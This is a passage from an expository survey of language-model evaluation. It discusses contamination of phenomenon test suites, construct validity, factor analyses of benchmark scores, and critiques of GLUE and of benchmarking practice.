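Wang and Heckel tested the method only on mathematics and medical diagnosis, not on phenomenon test suites, though it might seem ideal for those because it needs no training set. Rewarding the most common answer works only if that answer is usually right. When they skipped the labelled example on the medical benchmark, one small model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93 percent of its answers. BERT accepted every HANS inference that swapped subject and object, so a similar reward would presumably have strengthened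 the mistake. A single labelled example might not be enough to prevent this.

### Are phenomenon test suites exposed too?

Phenomenon test suites can enter training data in the same ways as applied benchmarks. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues list three routes, none of which depends on what the test measures: developers may collect the test files from public websites, train on the older texts from which the test was made, or store the questions that researchers send to their models and train on them later. The Diverse NLI Collection, for example, reuses existing datasets, and many of its puns are old jokes that appear all over the web. Small handmade suites can also leak through papers, which keep quoting their examples, often with the answers.

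It is unclear how much of the phenomenon test suites current models have memorized. Golchin and Surdeanu's experiments cover WNLI and RTE but none of these suites, and the studies of equal fine-tuning don't include any either.

The effect of exposure would also depend on the test's format. A model that had memorized the answers to FraCaS could score well without understanding quantifiers. Exposure to BLiMP is less likely to raise a model's score, because the published files contain both the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence of each pair. Seeing both should make both more probable, which wouldn't necessarily help the model prefer the right one. In some tests, memorizing could lower the score. In Yoon and colleagues' negation test, for example, a model that had memorized the original version of a question might be more likely to repeat its answer when it should give a different one.

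Suites built from templates have an advantage because researchers who suspect contamination can generate new sentences with different words. But a developer could still train a model on new sentences from any published template, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. To detect this, researchers would have to test the same phenomenon in sentences with a different structure, preferably unpublished ones.

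## Do the two kinds of test measure one ability or several?

Even a test that no model has seen in training can measure something other than what its makers intended. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe traits such as intelligence directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for tests of such traits. Researchers start from a claim about what a test measures and work out which scores should correlate if the claim is true. If GLUE and a negation suite both measured one general ability to understand English, models' scores on the two should correlate about as closely as scores on two versions of the same test. If negation were a separate ability, scores on two negation suites should correlate more closely with each other than either set does with GLUE scores.

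### Four kinds of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which are relevant to GLUE and the phenomenon test suites.

A test has content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. GLUE's nine tasks are a narrow sample of "general language understanding", because in each one the model labels or rates one or two short texts. None requires a model to follow a conversation or write a summary. A negation suite has less to cover, so its makers can list the forms that negation takes and look for gaps. The stress test that adds "and false is not true" to a hypothesis has low content validity as a test of negation, because a model can safely ignore the added negation.

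Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence of this for GLUE, because their models ranked in nearly the same order when tested on the same tasks with text from other sources. Two negation suites should also rank models similarly, though one may be much harder than the other. A gap between one model's scores, such as 99 percent on one suite and 47 percent on the other, is not evidence against convergence. That would require comparing several models to see whether those that do best on the easier suite also do best on the harder one.

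A test has discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Kearns (2025) gives an example from mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlated no better with each other than with scores on history trivia, nobody could attribute them to a specifically mathematical ability. Likewise, if a negation suite correlates as well with a quiz on capital cities as with another negation suite, it gives no evidence of a separate ability to handle negation. GLUE is meant to measure language understanding more broadly, so it should correlate with many tests of language, but less with a test of arithmetic.

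Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance elsewhere. GLUE scores should predict how well systems do the work that its tasks represent, such as sorting new reviews by sentiment, while scores on a negation suite should predict how well systems handle other sentences with negation. A negation suite might correctly predict which model will misread "no sign of a fracture" but predict GLUE averages poorly, because so few GLUE answers depend on negation. Studies that correlate suite scores with applied-task averages therefore test a stronger claim than a suite's makers need to defend.

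### A shared format can look like a shared ability

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking convergent and discriminant validity together. Under their proposal, researchers test at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

Suppose that a group of models takes four tests. Two cover negation and two cover quantifiers. For each ability, one test uses NLI pairs and the other uses open questions about a passage. The two abilities are completely unrelated, and so are the skills of dealing with the two formats. A model's score on each test is

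score = 0.6 × ability + 0.7 × skill with the format + error

Ability and format skill both have a standard deviation of 1, and the error is just large enough to give the scores a standard deviation of 1 too. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.6² = 0.36, and two tests in the same format correlate at 0.7² = 0.49.

| | Negation, NLI | Quantifiers, NLI | Negation, questions | Quantifiers, questions |
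|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, NLI | 1 | | | |
| Quantifiers, NLI | 0.49 | 1 | | |
| Negation, questions | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | |
| Quantifiers, questions | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1 |

Among the four tests, the two negation tests agree less than the two NLI tests, which have a correlation of 0.49. A researcher who had only the NLI tests could not make this comparison and might wrongly conclude from their correlation that negation and quantifiers depend on one ability.

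A shared task format could affect comparisons with GLUE. The diagnostic set, the Diverse NLI Collection and Curriculum all use NLI, as do four of GLUE's nine tasks. Skill with this format may help explain why the 2018 diagnostic scores followed MNLI accuracy more closely than they followed the GLUE average.

A difference in format can also make two tests of the same ability seem to measure different abilities. Waldis and colleagues tested models on the same BLiMP tasks in two ways and got almost unrelated rankings.

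### The latent factor model

With dozens of tests, a table of correlations becomes hard to read. Psychologists summarize it with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. In the simplest version, with one ability,

score of model j on test i = λᵢ × abilityⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on the ability. The error includes luck and anything peculiar to that test, such as confusing instructions. If scores and ability have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72, and the ability explains 81 percent (0.9²) of the variation in the first test's scores.

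With several abilities, the formula becomes x = Lf + e, where x lists a model's scores, f lists its abilities, e lists the errors, and L is a table of loadings, one for each pair of test and ability. Software looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If negation and question answering relied on distinct abilities, negation suites should load mainly on one factor and question-answering tasks on another.

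However, the method doesn't establish what a factor represents. This is a serious problem for language models because, unlike people, they vary greatly in size and in the computing power used to train them, and increasing either improves scores on most tests. Suppose that ten tests measure ten unrelated skills, and that a model's score on each is 0.8 × size + 0.6 × skill, again in standard units. Any two tests then correlate at 0.64, and a factor analysis finds one factor that explains 64 percent of the variation. Among models of equal size, the correlations would be zero.

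A factor that rises with model size doesn't show that two tests require the same ability, because separate abilities that all improve with size would produce the same pattern. The factor could still reflect a general ability that grows with size, just as children's abilities grow with age.

### Factor analyses of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They found that three factors explained 82 percent of the variation in scores, and they interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

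BLiMP, a phenomenon test suite among the 27 tasks, loaded 0.80 on the language modeling factor and close to zero on the other two. Its correlations with some of the other tasks follow the same pattern.

| Task | Correlation with BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Predicting the text of tweets | 0.81 |
| Predicting text from an international collection of English | 0.79 |
| Answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 0.46 |
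| Classifying film reviews (IMDB) | 0.15 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.15 |

At face value, this supports the 2018 suggestion that the two kinds of test overlap only partly. Models that more often preferred grammatical sentences were moderately better at answering questions about a passage and hardly better at classifying reviews. But BLiMP and the text-prediction tasks both use the probabilities that a model assigns to ordinary text, while tasks like GSM8K use the answers it writes. The "language modeling" factor could therefore reflect the test format at least as much as an ability. Consistent with this, instruction-tuned models tended to score lower on language modeling (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). The tuning may make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making its grammar worse.

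The sample is also small, at 29 language models, so one outlier can distort many correlations. The smallest InstructGPT model had a language modeling score of −4.00, while the other 28 ranged from −1.65 to 1.22. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few language models. A second analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, produced similar groups.

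Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed how 591 models scored on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Besides a general factor, they found a smaller one that combined reading with specialized knowledge. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only acquired expertise. Ilić had earlier analyzed 88 systems from the GLUE leaderboard and found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variation. That analysis did not include the diagnostic set. The leaderboard also mixes early systems with much stronger later ones, so general progress could account for much of the factor.

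More recent results look similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, and some extra agreement between two benchmarks that depend on knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that the dominant factor becomes even stronger after models receive equal fine-tuning.

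Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, provide the clearest evidence of a link with training compute. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families, such as the Llama 2 models, on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and the like. They used principal component analysis, a related method that has no error term. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation and the first three about 97 percent. Within a family,

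component score ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

where θ and ν are constants for that family. The fit was close, with compute explaining more than 90 percent of the variation in the first component. Families differed in how much they gained from the same compute, so the component is not just another name for compute. It is still what one would expect if separate abilities all improved with training.

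Kearns tried to separate size from ability, using 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. To remove the effect of size, Kearns first fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(log n − b)])

Here n is the number of parameters in the model, c is the score from guessing, b is the difficulty of the subtask and a is how steeply scores rise with size. Size explained 12 to 52 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. With its effect removed, the average correlation was still 0.48, so differences in size can't explain all the agreement. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in training time and training text.

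Kearns then compared factor models with and without a term for size, and with and without a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curves. The percentages below measure how much of the variation the factors explain.

| Factor model | Largest factor (%) | Second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no term for size | 72 | 16 |
| Straightened scores, no term for size | 41 | 37 |
| Straightened scores, with a term for size | 41 | 36 |

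Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size, and that including size in the model shows it to be an illusion. The middle row is a problem for this conclusion, because straightening the scores was enough to split the factor, and adding size afterwards changed almost nothing. The single large factor may have come partly from fitting straight lines to scores that level off at the bottom and top. Including size still improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity. The combined model's average error in predicting scores on left-out subtasks was 1.16, against 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant.

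Of these analyses, only the one by Burnell and colleagues included an established phenomenon test suite. A few of the subtasks that Kearns used are similar to phenomenon tests, such as those on sarcasm, ambiguous pronouns and the order of adjectives. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) tested 240 language models on items from GLUE's diagnostic set, but did so to predict how the items would work as a test for people. To find out whether applied tasks and phenomenon suites measure the same ability, researchers would need to test many models with similar amounts of training on several phenomena, each in at least two formats, and on applied tasks in the same formats.

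### What may a benchmark claim?

Even if such a study found one strong factor, researchers would disagree about whether a benchmark can measure general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no fixed dataset can. Its title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

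The paper argues that adding tasks would not fix GLUE. GLUE's designers did not derive its tasks from a theory of which skills understanding requires. The tasks leave out pragmatics, the way context affects what a speaker means, and do not properly cover negation. Shared benchmarks became common in the 1980s for speech recognition and machine translation, where the test closely resembled the intended use. The paper argues that benchmarks should return to such well-defined tasks. For broader questions about what a model can do, it recommends other methods, including test suites and error analysis.

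This is a good argument against treating a high GLUE score as proof of understanding, but it is less convincing against using a benchmark to make predictions. A school exam also covers a small and partly arbitrary selection of topics, yet it can predict how students will do on others. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores to predict GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents, fitting the relationship only on weaker models. Phenomenon suites are finite too, so concluding from one suite that a model "understands negation" is the same mistake on a smaller scale.

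Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that evaluation is broken but want to repair the benchmarks. They set four criteria:

- Good performance on the benchmark should reflect real ability at the task.
- The labels should be reliable.
- The test should be large enough to detect real differences between good systems.
- The benchmark should discourage harmful social bias.

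By their account, most current benchmarks fail. The first criterion is the hardest to apply, and they knew of no simple test for it.

They also doubt the popular remedy of collecting examples that existing models get wrong, arguing that it "only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". If a model is weak at arithmetic, for example, people trying to fool it will write many questions about numbers, and the test will measure that model's weaknesses more than language ability. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results on Adversarial NLI suggest that adversarial data can still reduce surface cues, but that doesn't make it a representative sample of inferences.

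Another way to narrow the claim is to divide language ability in two. In the 2023 paper *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people's intentions. Their evidence from neuroscience includes some people with severe aphasia who have lost much of their grammar but can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. The researchers judged that the language models of the time were close to people in formal competence and much less consistent in functional competence.

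The distinction between phenomenon suites and applied tasks doesn't match the distinction between formal and functional competence. BLiMP, a phenomenon suite, is mostly a test of formal competence, but so is CoLA, one of GLUE's nine tasks. GLUE's diagnostic set also tests specific phenomena, yet it has a category for knowledge of the world, which is part of functional competence. Negation is hard to place, since a model needs grammar to find what "not" applies to and some reasoning to work out what follows.

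The distinction between grammar and world knowledge fits the finding by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues that grammar scores level off with much less pretraining text than scores on most SuperGLUE tasks. It also gives a reason to report the two separately. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" similarly objects that GLUE treats them as equivalent problems, even though knowledge of a language carries over from one subject to another and knowledge of the world has no natural limit.

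### The review of 445 benchmarks

The disagreement over GLUE concerns one unusually well-studied benchmark. Bean and colleagues examined how newer benchmarks justify their claims. They searched about 46,000 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the selected papers.

| What the paper did | Share of papers (%) |
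|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0 |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) concerned concepts that researchers define differently or unclearly, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

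Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and score its components separately.
2. Measure only that, and check whether the answer format affects the results.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
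7. Analyze the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

GLUE reuses existing datasets, and its average score hides the scores on individual tasks. The phenomenon suites usually define what they test more precisely, but the answer format can largely determine the result, as it did in Yanaka and Yamamoto's experiment on negation. The review recommends testing the skills the format requires separately, so that researchers can tell whether a model failed because of the format or because it didn't understand.

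In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the review to support the harsher judgment that a lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review's figures don't support a judgment that strong. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still introduce a valid test, and other researchers can supply the evidence later. A review of the original papers would miss much of what we know about GLUE's validity, including the human baselines, the hypothesis-only results and HANS, because it came from papers published after GLUE's datasets.
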